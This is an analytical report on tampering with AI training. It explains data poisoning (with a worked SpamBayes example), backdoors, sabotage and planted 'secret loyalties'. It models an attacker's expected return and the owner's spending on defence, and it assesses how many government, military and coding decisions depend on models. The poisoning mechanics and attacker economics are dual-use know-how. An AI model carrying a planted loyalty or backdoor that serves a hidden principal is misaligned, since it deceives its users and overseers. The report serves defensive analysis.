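# Tampering with AI training: whether it could change important decisions, and whether valuable models invite it

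## How a model is trained, and what it means to tamper with training

Tampering with AI training means deliberately altering an artificial intelligence model, without authorisation, while its developers are still building it. The attacker may change the data that the model learns from, the code that runs the training, or a saved copy of the half-finished model. They may want to make the finished model worse, or to steer what it later advises or does. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates the first such attacks to 2006, against software for recognising computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

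Much more now depends on AI models. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, published in 2026, argues that every responsibility AI systems take on makes covert influence over them more valuable to a malicious actor. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, likewise expect attackers' incentives to grow as the systems become more capable. Judging these claims requires some idea of what an attacker would alter.

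### From data to weights

A spam filter shows the principle on a small scale. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ordinary ones, counted how often each word occurred in each set, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a message containing the word is spam. The probability was 0.99 for "madam" and 0.01 for "describe". For each new message, the program picked the fifteen words with probabilities furthest from a neutral 0.5, combined them using Bayes' rule (a formula for weighing several pieces of evidence together), and treated anything above 0.9 as spam. Graham had spent about six months writing rules by hand before trying this, and the counts revealed signals he had never thought of, such as "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which was as good an indicator of spam as any pornographic term.

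Nobody wrote those rules. They came out of the mail, so different mail would have produced different rules. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied SpamBayes, a popular filter that grew out of Graham's ideas. It gives each word a raw score:

score = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose "quotation" occurs in 40 of 4,000 legitimate messages and in none of 4,000 spam messages, so its score is 0. Adding 100 spam messages that all contain the word, a little over 1% of the enlarged collection, raises s to about 2.4% (100 of 4,100), while h stays at 1%. The score rises to about 0.71, and the word now counts as evidence of spam, although the filter's code has not changed.

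Nelson and colleagues tried this on a larger scale, modelling an organisation that regularly retrains one shared filter on everybody's mail. They found that 101 hostile messages in a training set of about 10,000 made the filter classify so much legitimate mail as spam or uncertain that most users would gain nothing by keeping it. Those messages were only 1% of the set but a much larger share of its text, because they were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the hostile mail contained more than six times as many words as the original collection. In a narrower attack aimed at one expected email, a well-informed attacker could keep that email out of the inbox 90% of the time. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a contractor might do this to stop rival bids from being read.

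The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents also get their behaviour from data, but they involve vastly more numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a model as a network of simple processing units, in which each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the model makes mistakes on its training examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The final weights determine what the model does. They play the same role as the word scores in a spam filter, but they don't form a list that anyone can read. Banerjee and Aarne note that this matters for security, because a security tool can flag an altered line of code in ordinary software, whereas poisoned data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and may leave no obvious trace.

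Developers train such a model in stages. They first collect text, code and images, mostly from the internet, then filter them and remove duplicates. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, trains the model on billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, using smaller, selected datasets and much human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples from a particular domain. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as judged by human raters or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. Developers then add a chat interface, content filters and web access,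 release the product, and keep adjusting it.

The training pipeline consists of all the data, code, people, computers and saved versions that go into training a model. It seldom belongs to one organisation. Vassilev and colleagues observe that different parties often collect the data, train the model and build the application, and that many developers start from a model someone else pretrained.

### Tampering, theft and run-time attacks

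Tampering with training changes a model's weights, and any copy of the altered weights includes the change. Theft and run-time attacks leave the weights as they were. A thief who copies the weights gains something valuable, but the owner's customers keep getting the same answers as before. A run-time attacker works on a finished model through its inputs, its instructions or the search results it reads. For example, the model may treat hostile text in a web page as a command. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Once the hostile text is gone from the input, the model itself is no different.

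Graham wanted every user to have a separate spam filter, trained on that user's own mail, partly so that spammers couldn't tune their messages against a single filter. But developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, so many products are built on a small number of models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a weakness in one of these models can carry over to a wide range of applications and users, and they cite research in which backdoors survived further training by a later developer.

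Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the point with an invented scenario set in 2028. Intelligence officers corrupt a single coding model instead of breaking into codebases one at a time, and the flaws spread through the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies. Nobody finds out for nine months. The scenario assumes success at every step, but its comparison of effort is sound, since one alteration replaces thousands of separate intrusions.

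How widely a change spreads depends on the stage of training at which it is made. Every model that developers derive from a base model may inherit a change made in pretraining, while a change to one company's customised version affects only that company's users. The operator of an online model can fix it for everyone at once by replacing it, but nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. Even if every copy of a model contains a planted behaviour, most copies may never show it.

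### The 2006 taxonomy

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), which sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first is influence. A "causative" attack alters what the system learns, while an "exploratory" attack only probes the system for mistakes it already makes. The second is specificity, which ranges from attacks on one particular case to indiscriminate attacks, where almost any failure will do. The third is the kind of harm, which is either that the system wrongly accepts something hostile or that it makes so many errors that it becomes useless to its owner. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later gave a spam-filter example for every combination.

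| | Wrong acceptance | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|
| **Alters learning, targeted** | After training on doctored mail, the filter passes one planned spam message | After training on doctored mail, the filter blocks one particular message |
| **Alters learning, indiscriminate** | The filter passes any one of several planned messages | The filter blocks ordinary mail across the board |
| **Only probes, targeted** | The spammer disguises one chosen message | The attacker floods one chosen inbox |
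| **Only probes, indiscriminate** | The spammer disguises whichever message is easiest | The attacker floods any of several inboxes |

Tampering with training is in the upper half of the table. The two columns are less useful now than the rows, because they suit a system with two possible answers. A model that drafts a policy briefing can mislead its reader without wrongly admitting or blocking anything. Vassilev and colleagues therefore use a wider category, which covers any attack that makes a system work against its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants.

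The 2006 paper also gave an early estimate of how much work tampering takes. The estimate is for a detector that draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its N past observations, treats anything outside the sphere as abnormal, and retrains on whatever it has accepted. To move the sphere's centre by D radii, an attacker must insert at least N(e^D − 1) points. Moving it by one radius takes about 1.7 times as many points as the honest data contained, and moving it by three takes 19 times as many. On this model, tampering seems to require a lot of inserted data, and the requirement grows with the amount of honest data. SpamBayes, by contrast, failed when the attacker controlled 1% of the messages, although those messages were very long. The amount an attacker has to change evidently depends on the learning method and the goal. Barreno and colleagues added that systems that never stop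 learning give an attacker more openings, and that gradual attacks on them may be hard to detect.

### Kinds of tampering

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, distinguishes poisoning that raises a model's overall error rate, poisoning that causes errors on a few chosen inputs, and poisoning that installs a backdoor.

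A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. Graham's spam filter learned something similar without anyone planting it. He received a lot of mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so the word became what he called "a kind of password" for reaching him. In a backdoor, an attacker chooses the password and gets the model to learn it. Vassilev and colleagues note that an effective trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would appear often enough to make users suspicious.

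Sabotage is tampering meant to make a model worse, for example less capable or more wasteful of computing power, without steering it toward a particular goal. Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy to catch because developers already measure performance. They distinguish it from "subversion", in which the model itself comes to serve the attacker.

The most ambitious form of subversion is a secret loyalty, a deliberately planted and undisclosed tendency to advance one actor's interests. The 2026 paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that actor the "principal", such as a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. Writers disagree about what counts as a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that scheme for the attacker across many situations without needing a trigger, and they judge that current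 models lack the awareness and agency for this. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* includes narrower cases, down to a model that takes one fixed action when given one password. The broader definition is more practical because it covers things people can already build, but it includes narrow loyalties, and demonstrating one of those is weak evidence for the scheming kind.

Intent is part of the definition of a secret loyalty. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, the model had no secret loyalty, even if the effect on users was similar, because nobody had planted one.

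One attack can be data poisoning, a backdoor and a secret loyalty at once, because the terms describe different aspects of it. "Data poisoning" refers to how the model was changed, "backdoor" to when the change affects its behavior, and "secret loyalty" to whom the change serves.

Information security has long had three goals: confidentiality (keeping secrets), availability (keeping a system running) and integrity (keeping it free of unauthorised change). Stealing weights violates confidentiality. Every kind of tampering described above violates integrity, including sabotage that ends in loss of service. Some researchers use "integrity" differently. Barreno and colleagues used it only for the wrong-acceptance column, and Vassilev and colleagues apply it to run-time attacks that alter nothing in the model. Banerjee and Aarne keep the older meaning, freedom from unauthorised change, which fits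 tampering best. They also argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three goals in AI, because customers notice an outage at once and work to protect weights from theft is already under way.

### The question as a chain

Tampering is worthwhile only if three conditions hold. It must change the model that the developer finally releases, the changed model must change a decision, and the changed decision must be worth more to someone than the effort and expense of the attack and the risk of getting caught. For the contractor with the spam filter, the doctored mail must shift the word scores, the buyer must miss the rival's bid and choose differently as a result, and the contract must be worth more than the effort, expense and risk. If either of the first two conditions fails, the attacker bears all of these for no gain.

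## Why a more valuable model is a more attractive target

The contractor with the spam filter has to compare what the attack might earn with what it might cost. Researchers have analysed attacks on learning systems this way since 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues modelled a spammer and a spam detector as two players in a game. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, trace the approach to the 2004 paper and add that most research still assumes an attacker who always attacks and a defender who always defends, whether or not it is worthwhile. If attackers behaved like that, a model's value would not affect whether anyone tampered with it.

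### Who has made the argument

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, expected attacks on training data to increase as wearable devices, cars, smart houses and robots kept learning after people bought them, because an attacker who cannot break into such a device's software can still feed it bad data. In their analysis, the attacker weighs the usefulness of the altered model against the amount of data that has to change, but the analysis does not include money. Paudice and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, observed that machine learning increasingly supports important economic assets and that attackers can target the learning systems themselves.

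Writers on current AI systems connect a model's usefulness to the incentive to tamper with it. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of North Korea, which would have a strong incentive to put a backdoor in the US government's AI agents if it learned that the agents were speeding up bureaucratic work. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes AI responsibilities that now range from military targeting to developing the next generation of models.

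Mei and Zhu expected attacks to become easier, while the two later works predict that they will become more rewarding. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted instead that better detection would make poisoning more expensive in the following years, which might discourage some attackers. All of these predictions could be right, so the overall effect depends on how they combine.

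### The attacker's expected return

An attacker's average gain after costs and penalties, R, is:

R = p·f·n·g·T − C − d·L

The first five terms describe the gain. The chance that the tampering works in the released model is p, which is below 1 because, for instance, a filter may remove the poisoned data before training. If the tampering works, it flips a share f of the targeted decisions in the attacker's favour. This share falls when a person checks the model's answers or a second system can overrule them. There are n targeted decisions a year, the attacker earns an average of g from each flipped decision, and the change lasts T years before somebody removes it.

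*Hacking AI*, a primer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that developers often can't patch flaws in machine learning as they would in ordinary software, which leaves lasting openings for attackers. That would make T long. But for an online model that the operator can replace with a clean earlier version, T depends mainly on how long it takes anyone to notice.

The remaining terms describe what the attacker stands to lose. C is the cost of the attack, including staff, computing power and any bribes. The chance of being identified is d, and L is the loss to the attacker if that happens. L varies a good deal between attackers. Banerjee and Aarne write that a state risks diplomatic harm and perhaps sanctions, while an employee risks prosecution. They add that, as far as they know, no court has ruled on whether the main US computer-crime law applies to employees who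 use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

The five terms of the gain are multiplied together, so if any of them is close to zero, the whole gain is too. More importantly, n and g appear only on the gain side. Someone who has altered a model doesn't have to alter it again for each decision it makes.

In an invented example, a bank uses a model to detect fraud, and a criminal group wants the model to approve its transactions. The model checks 2,000 of the group's transactions a year, and each approval is worth $1,500 to the group. The tampering has a 20% chance of working (p = 0.2). If it works, the model approves all of the group's transactions (f = 1) until the bank removes the change after half a year (T = 0.5). The attack costs $100,000, and there is a 30% chance that the police identify the group (d = 0.3), which would cost it $1m. The expected gain is 0.2 × 1 × 2,000 × $1,500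 × 0.5 = $300,000, and the cost plus the expected penalty is $100,000 + 0.3 × $1m = $400,000. R is therefore −$100,000, so the group would lose money on average by attacking.

The table shows what happens if the number of transactions rises to 20,000 and if the bank then responds in different ways.

| Invented case | Expected gain | Cost plus expected penalty | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 transactions a year | $300,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
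| 20,000 transactions a year | $3m | $400,000 | +$2.6m |
| 20,000, and better defence cuts p to 0.02 | $300,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| 20,000, and the bank removes the change after 18 days (T = 0.05) | $300,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| 20,000, and the police are certain to identify the group (d = 1) | $3m | $1.1m | +$1.9m |

With ten times as many transactions, an attack that would have lost money becomes very profitable. If better defence cuts the chance of success to a tenth of what it was, R returns to its original value. Removing the change ten times sooner has the same effect. Being certain to identify the attacker isn't enough to deter this attack, because the penalty stays at $1m while the prize has grown to $3m. Greater value therefore raises the incentive to tamper only if defence, cost and penalty don't rise with it.

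The formula also shows that tampering is profitable when the decisions at stake in a year, n·g, are worth more than (C + d·L) / (p·f·T). For the bank's original defences, this break-even point is $4m a year, or about 2,700 transactions. With p at 0.02, it is $40m a year.

However, the terms aren't independent. In the profitable case, a successful group would take $15m in half a year, and a bank losing money at that rate would start looking for the cause long before the six months were up. Stealing faster shortens T and probably raises d. A careful attacker would therefore flip fewer decisions than the model allows, which lowers f, so the true return grows more slowly than in the table. No one knows these numbers precisely, either. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) handles this uncertainty from the victim's side. It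 gives each attack, including poisoning, a likelihood and a range of possible damage, then uses repeated random draws to produce a distribution of losses instead of a single figure.

### How much an owner should spend on defence

Whether defence keeps up with value depends on how much owners choose to spend. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the standard economic model of this choice. In it, a firm holds information that an attacker may try to breach. The expected loss is the chance of an attack, times the chance that it succeeds, times the damage. Spending on security lowers the chance of success, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

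Suppose the expected loss is $4m without any spending, the first $1m of spending halves it, and $2m cuts it to a third. The total cost (spending plus remaining expected loss) is lowest, at $3m, when spending is $1m, a quarter of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of curves relating spending to remaining risk, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the original expected loss. According to Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, two later proofs extended the rule to every curve on which an extra dollar never cuts the remaining risk by a larger percentage than the dollar before it.

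The 37% ceiling applies to the budget as a share of the expected loss, so the budget in dollars can still grow with the stakes. If the expected loss in the example rises tenfold to $40m, the best budget rises from $1m to about $5.3m. That larger budget cuts the chance of a breach by a factor of only about 3.2, the square root of ten.

Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gets the same square root from a model of a firm that decides both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. When the firm defends itself optimally, the chance of a breach is 1/√(λθ), where λ measures how damaging a breach would be and θ measures how capable the AI is. If λθ is 4, the firm buys one unit of defence for each unit of AI it deploys, and the chance is 50%. If λθ is 40, it buys 5.3 units and the chance is 16%. If λθ is 1 or less, defending the AI isn't worth the money. The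 model covers cyber risk in general, not tampering with training, and assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access than their controls can safely contain.

If p in the fraud example followed this square-root rule, raising the stakes tenfold would lower it from 0.2 to about 0.063, and R would be about +$549,000. Tampering would still be profitable, even though the bank had spent the amount that was best for itself. The bank stops spending when another dollar no longer saves it a dollar, which may happen before tampering stops being profitable.

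In Choi's model, a firm may respond to a more capable system by deploying it less when breaches are very damaging, because the extra security burden outweighs the extra productivity. The stakes therefore don't automatically grow each time models improve. This effect holds only over a certain range of capability, and it disappears if better controls limit what the system can reach.

Two other features of the Gordon-Loeb model matter for training pipelines. Gordon and Loeb's own business school, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), notes that the best budget doesn't always rise with vulnerability, because a firm may get more for its money by protecting information of medium vulnerability. An owner who thinks that data from the open web is nearly impossible to secure could reasonably spend little on securing it. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under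 clustered attacks* (2025) explains that the original model also treats its main quantities as constants. The stakes of a widely used AI model, however, can grow a great deal between one budget and the next.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to AI, recommending that an organisation spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls for its AI agents, such as human review and automatic cut-offs. It adds that an organisation can't know what those controls are worth if it can't reconstruct what its agents did. This problem is worse for tampering, because an owner who has never found any has little basis for estimating the expected loss.

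### What changes when the attacker reacts

In the Gordon-Loeb model the chance of an attack is a fixed number. Ebel and Mitra replace it with an attacker who decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt has a cost and the same independent chance of success, and a single success wins the whole prize. They show that a rational attacker stays away altogether when the chance of success per attempt is below

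1 − e^(−cost of one attempt / gain)

If an attempt costs $10,000, this threshold is about 1% when success is worth $1m and about 0.1% when it is worth $10m. The owner must therefore make the defences about ten times better to keep the attacker away when the prize grows tenfold. This is a much stricter requirement than the square-root relationship in Choi's model.

Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach the threshold the "Price of Deterrence". In one of their examples, the owner's loss and the attacker's gain are both 10 units, each attempt costs 1 unit, and a single attempt on an undefended system has a 75% chance of success. Deterring the attacker completely costs about 6.9 units. An owner who followed the Gordon-Loeb model and planned for a single attempt would spend only about 1.7 units, which cuts the chance of success per attempt to 27%. It would then be worth trying three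 or four times, which would give the attacker about a 69% chance of getting in. With these numbers, full deterrence is also the cheapest option for the owner.

As the owner spends more on defence, the attacker at first tries harder to make up for it. Beyond a certain point the extra effort is no longer worthwhile, so the attacker cuts back and finally gives up. The owner's best choice can therefore jump from doing little or nothing to paying for full deterrence. This choice depends mostly on the owner's potential loss relative to the attacker's potential gain, each adjusted for the cost of effort. When the owner has far more to lose than the attacker has to gain, full deterrence is the best choice.

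The assumption that attempts are easy and repeatable fits planting text on the open web better than it fits tampering by an insider. Anyone can keep posting text in the hope that some future training run will include it, but an insider who gets caught can't try again.

Research on machine learning has produced similar games, though mostly for run-time attacks. In the game that Samsinger and colleagues analyse, an attack on a model pays if its success rate exceeds

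(cost per attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward + penalty for failure)

With a reward of $1,500, a cost of $15 and no penalty, an attack breaks even at a success rate of 1%. A penalty of $1,500 for each failure raises that rate to about 50%. Samsinger and colleagues think penalties are negligible in practice because most such crimes go unpunished, and conclude that a rational attacker will attack if there is even a slight chance of success. That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to tampering with training. Their attacker has to pay the initial costs in any case, so those costs don't affect the decision, but someone considering whether to poison a model can still save C by not starting.

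An owner might sensibly leave a model undefended even when attackers stand to gain from attacking it. One common defence against manipulated inputs is to include such inputs in training, but this makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In an example that Samsinger and colleagues take from earlier research, accuracy on ordinary images dropped from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculate that the undefended model gets more answers right overall unless at least 17% of its inputs are hostile, and they expect the real share to be much lower, perhaps 1%.

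Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) reach a similar conclusion for most businesses in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are hostile, protecting it is worth losing at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. That figure assumes that an error caused by an attacker costs no more than any other error, but they point out that it may cost orders of magnitude more. A borrower approved by mistake may still repay the loan, while a fraudster moves the money beyond the reach of the courts. If errors caused by attackers cost only ten times as much as ordinary ones, the same calculation justifies losing about 8.7 points. That would just cover the accuracy lost in the image example, but not the cost of training the protected model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computing bill.

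Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier game in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, using measurements from experiments on three types of model, with two training methods and four kinds of attack. They found that some cheap attacks that other researchers had dismissed as irrelevant in practice were worthwhile for attackers once their low cost was included. They also found that the best policy for owners was to hide as much as possible about their systems. Both findings are about run-time attacks, but the reasoning about cheap attacks applies more generally, because a small p doesn't protect a model if C is also small and the stakes are large.

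### The owner's revenue and the attacker's gain

The formula does not include what a model earns or saves for its owner, which is how people usually measure a model's value. An app that helps students with their homework could earn hundreds of millions of dollars while making few decisions that an outsider would pay to change. A payment filter inside a small bank earns nothing directly, but every transaction it approves could be worth money to a thief.

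The gain also depends on who the attacker is. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines a run-time attack in which someone publishes a false news item for AI trading agents to read. Writing the item with a language model costs less than one cent, however many agents read it. The study puts the profit from trading ahead of the misled agents at $10 per agent, but collecting it takes capital and access to a broker, which the attacker in the study doesn't have. So g is close to zero for that attacker but could be substantial for a trading firm.

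Banerjee and Aarne consider a version of this scheme that uses poisoned training data. The attacker would make a model too optimistic about certain shares, buy them, and wait for the model's users to push up the price. They doubt it would be profitable, because nobody can predict how much the model's advice will influence actual trades, the attacker has to time the purchases to fit the attack, and regulators watch for unusual trading. In the formula, f is uncertain and d is high.

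A state's gain may be large but have no price. North Korea wouldn't sell any influence it gained over American government agents, so any value of g is a judgement about how much the state wants the result. The formula still helps to compare targets, but a positive R in dollars no longer determines whether an attack is worthwhile.

### Cheaper ways to the same end

Even when R is positive, a rational attacker will tamper with training only if that beats every other way of getting the same thing, such as bribing an employee, stealing data or manipulating the finished model through its inputs. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of likely attackers because, in their view, ransomware, data theft and the theft of model weights offer much better returns for the skill required.

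Greater value also raises the return on the alternatives to tampering, so it doesn't settle this comparison. The choice can depend on how costs grow. Suppose the fraud group could instead bribe a bank employee to approve its transactions by hand for $1,300 each, leaving a profit of $200 per transaction. With 2,000 transactions a year, the group would make $200,000 in six months from bribery, while tampering would lose $100,000 on average. With 20,000 a year, bribery would make $2m in six months and tampering would make $2.6m on average. The total cost of bribes rises with every transaction but the cost of tampering doesn't, so tampering becomes more profitable relative to bribery as the number of transactions increases.

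Tampering loses this advantage when the alternative also requires nothing extra for each additional decision. The false news item is an example, since one item reaches every agent that reads the same feed. Tampering then needs another advantage, perhaps that it lasts longer or reaches models that never read the attacker's text.

### When others bear the harm

The models of defence spending count only the losses of the owner who pays for the defence. When a developer's model has been tampered with, much of the damage may fall on customers and on people who have never dealt with either. Economists call such effects externalities. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead private firms to invest less in cybersecurity than is best for society. This choice is rational for the firms because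 the benefit of the extra protection would go to others.

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) calculated how large the shortfall in security spending can be in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. Counting the harm to others raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of that expected harm. If a developer expects to lose $10m and outsiders expect to lose another $90m, the developer's own best budget is at most about $3.7m, and the best budget for society could be up to about $33m higher. The true gap may be much smaller, since both figures are upper limits, but the developer has no financial reason of its own to close it.

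Externalities weaken the link between a model's value and spending on its defence that brought R back below zero in the fraud example. The bank has good reason to spend more as the stakes rise, because it loses the money itself when its model approves a fraudulent payment. When a company sells a coding model to thousands of firms, an attacker's gain grows with all the software those firms write, but the company's own loss is mainly lost customers, damage to its reputation and any compensation courts award. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that reputation gives AI companies some incentive to prevent tampering, but they think market incentives alone are unlikely to get the required research and engineering funded.

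## Which important decisions now depend on trained models

In the fraud example, the number of targeted decisions, n, was the number of the group's transactions that the bank's model checked in a year. Nobody publishes such a figure for most widely used AI systems. Surveys count the people who use AI, governments list projects and contracts, and companies report how much of their code AI writes. Estimating n from any of these requires leaving out the uses that no outsider would pay to change, then determining how much the model influences the remaining decisions.

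A model decides when its output takes effect without anyone's approval, as when a filter blocks a card payment. It recommends when it proposes a choice that a person can accept or refuse. It informs when it only supplies material, such as a summary, for a choice that a person makes. Someone who alters a model that decides can flip nearly every decision they target. If the model recommends or informs, the share they can flip depends on how often people follow it.

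### Government offices

Banerjee and Aarne begin their report by claiming that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily. Later they put the figure at 64% and include people who use AI several times a week. The 64% comes from a June 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY (2024). EY's text uses the broader definition, but its chart labels the same people as daily users, which may explain the error. The survey also can't support a claim about federal employees in general, because only 90 of the 445 respondents worked for the federal government, and all 90 held senior grades. EY recruited from an online panel, and even a random sample of 90 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

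The polling company Gallup found much less use. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports that 21% of public-sector employees used AI daily or several times a week in the last quarter of 2025, and 43% used it at least a few times a year. Those figures include state and local staff, who used AI less than federal staff did in EY's survey. Use has grown since. *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (Semafor, 2026) reports that 30% of all US workers used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% used it daily. If government kept pace with other employers, about a quarter of its staff were using AI at least several times a week by mid-2026.

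Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. Gallup's 2026 figures imply that about 29% of them do. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share was 26% among those aged 18 to 49 and 20% among older workers (Stepler, 2026, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*).

Most of this use only informs decisions. The most common tasks in EY's survey were summarising text, preliminary research and brainstorming. The list of AI uses that US agencies have to publish is a better guide to the decisions themselves. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. The agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. The full list includes 170 law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, 166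 health uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and 17 uses at the Social Security Administration for services and benefits.

These are counts of uses, and a single use might affect ten cases a year or ten million. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not yet started, so the list overstates what depends on AI today. However, the high-impact count may be too low. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies moved 32 uses out of the higher-risk category, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. One group of these uses helps FBI field offices triage threats. An agent still decides how to respond to each threat, but if the office is short of time, agents may never reach the lowest-ranked reports, and the model's ranking then in effect determines the outcome.

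### Defence

The US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a general AI platform for its staff, in December 2025. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI. A day after Harper's article, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another official. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are more than half the workforce.

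The platform helps mainly with back-office work, so it mostly informs decisions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that AI models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, but the officials Harper quotes don't support this. They were counting users of a platform on an unclassified network, and they spoke of the spread of leading models to secret and top-secret networks as still to come.

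A smaller system has far more influence on individual decisions. Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, helps the US military choose and strike targets. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the process in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video, and analysts check the labels. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, and a person gives the order. A language model also answers analysts' questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

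Maven only makes recommendations, but it makes them very quickly. It helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, about 340 a day, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. With so few people, each recommendation is likely to get less human attention.

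Even 13,000 strikes is a tiny number by commercial standards, but an enemy would care a great deal about each one. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous weapon altered so that it doesn't attack anything with a certain visual marking. In Maven, the equivalent would be an image model that fails to flag certain vehicles. Altering the language model wouldn't achieve that, because it doesn't flag vehicles.

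Spending is the other common measure of military dependence on AI. Banerjee and Aarne write that the value of defence AI contracts rose from $269m to $4.3bn between August 2022 and August 2023. They took the numbers from *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024). Both amounts are potential values, the most the department would pay if it fully extended every contract. TIME pointed out that the money it had committed rose only from $190m to $557m. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) updates the series.

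| Contracts up to | Defence, potential value | All agencies, potential value | All agencies, money committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | $269m | $355m | $261m |
| September 2023 | $4.3bn | $4.6bn | $675m |
| March 2026 | $90.7bn | $91.8bn | $7.2bn |

The current figure is $90.7bn, about 21 times the one in Banerjee and Aarne. (Denford and colleagues give the increase as 1,605%, but their amounts imply about 2,000%.) The dates show that the earlier rise took more than a year. More importantly, potential value has become a worse guide over time, because committed money fell from 74% of it in the first row to 15% in the second and 8% in the third. The totals cover any contract with AI in its description. Denford and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the money goes to data centres, and a contract for computing power may not support any particular decision.

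### Software and AI research

When Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report, large technology companies said that AI generated 25–30% of their new code. Google's share has since reached 75%, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Google is not typical, though. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which 1,149 programmers and their managers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

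Google's engineers review the code that AI writes, so formally the model only makes recommendations. But a reviewer approves a whole change at once and may never separately consider most of the small choices in it, such as how to check a password or what to do when a connection fails.

Counting every code change still overstates n. If a bank accepts 10,000 AI-written changes a year and only 100 of them touch its login or payment systems, a thief has about 100 useful opportunities, though the thief may need only one. The formula adds up the gains from separate decisions. This suits fraudulent payments better than software, where a single flaw can give access to an entire system and a second flaw adds little.

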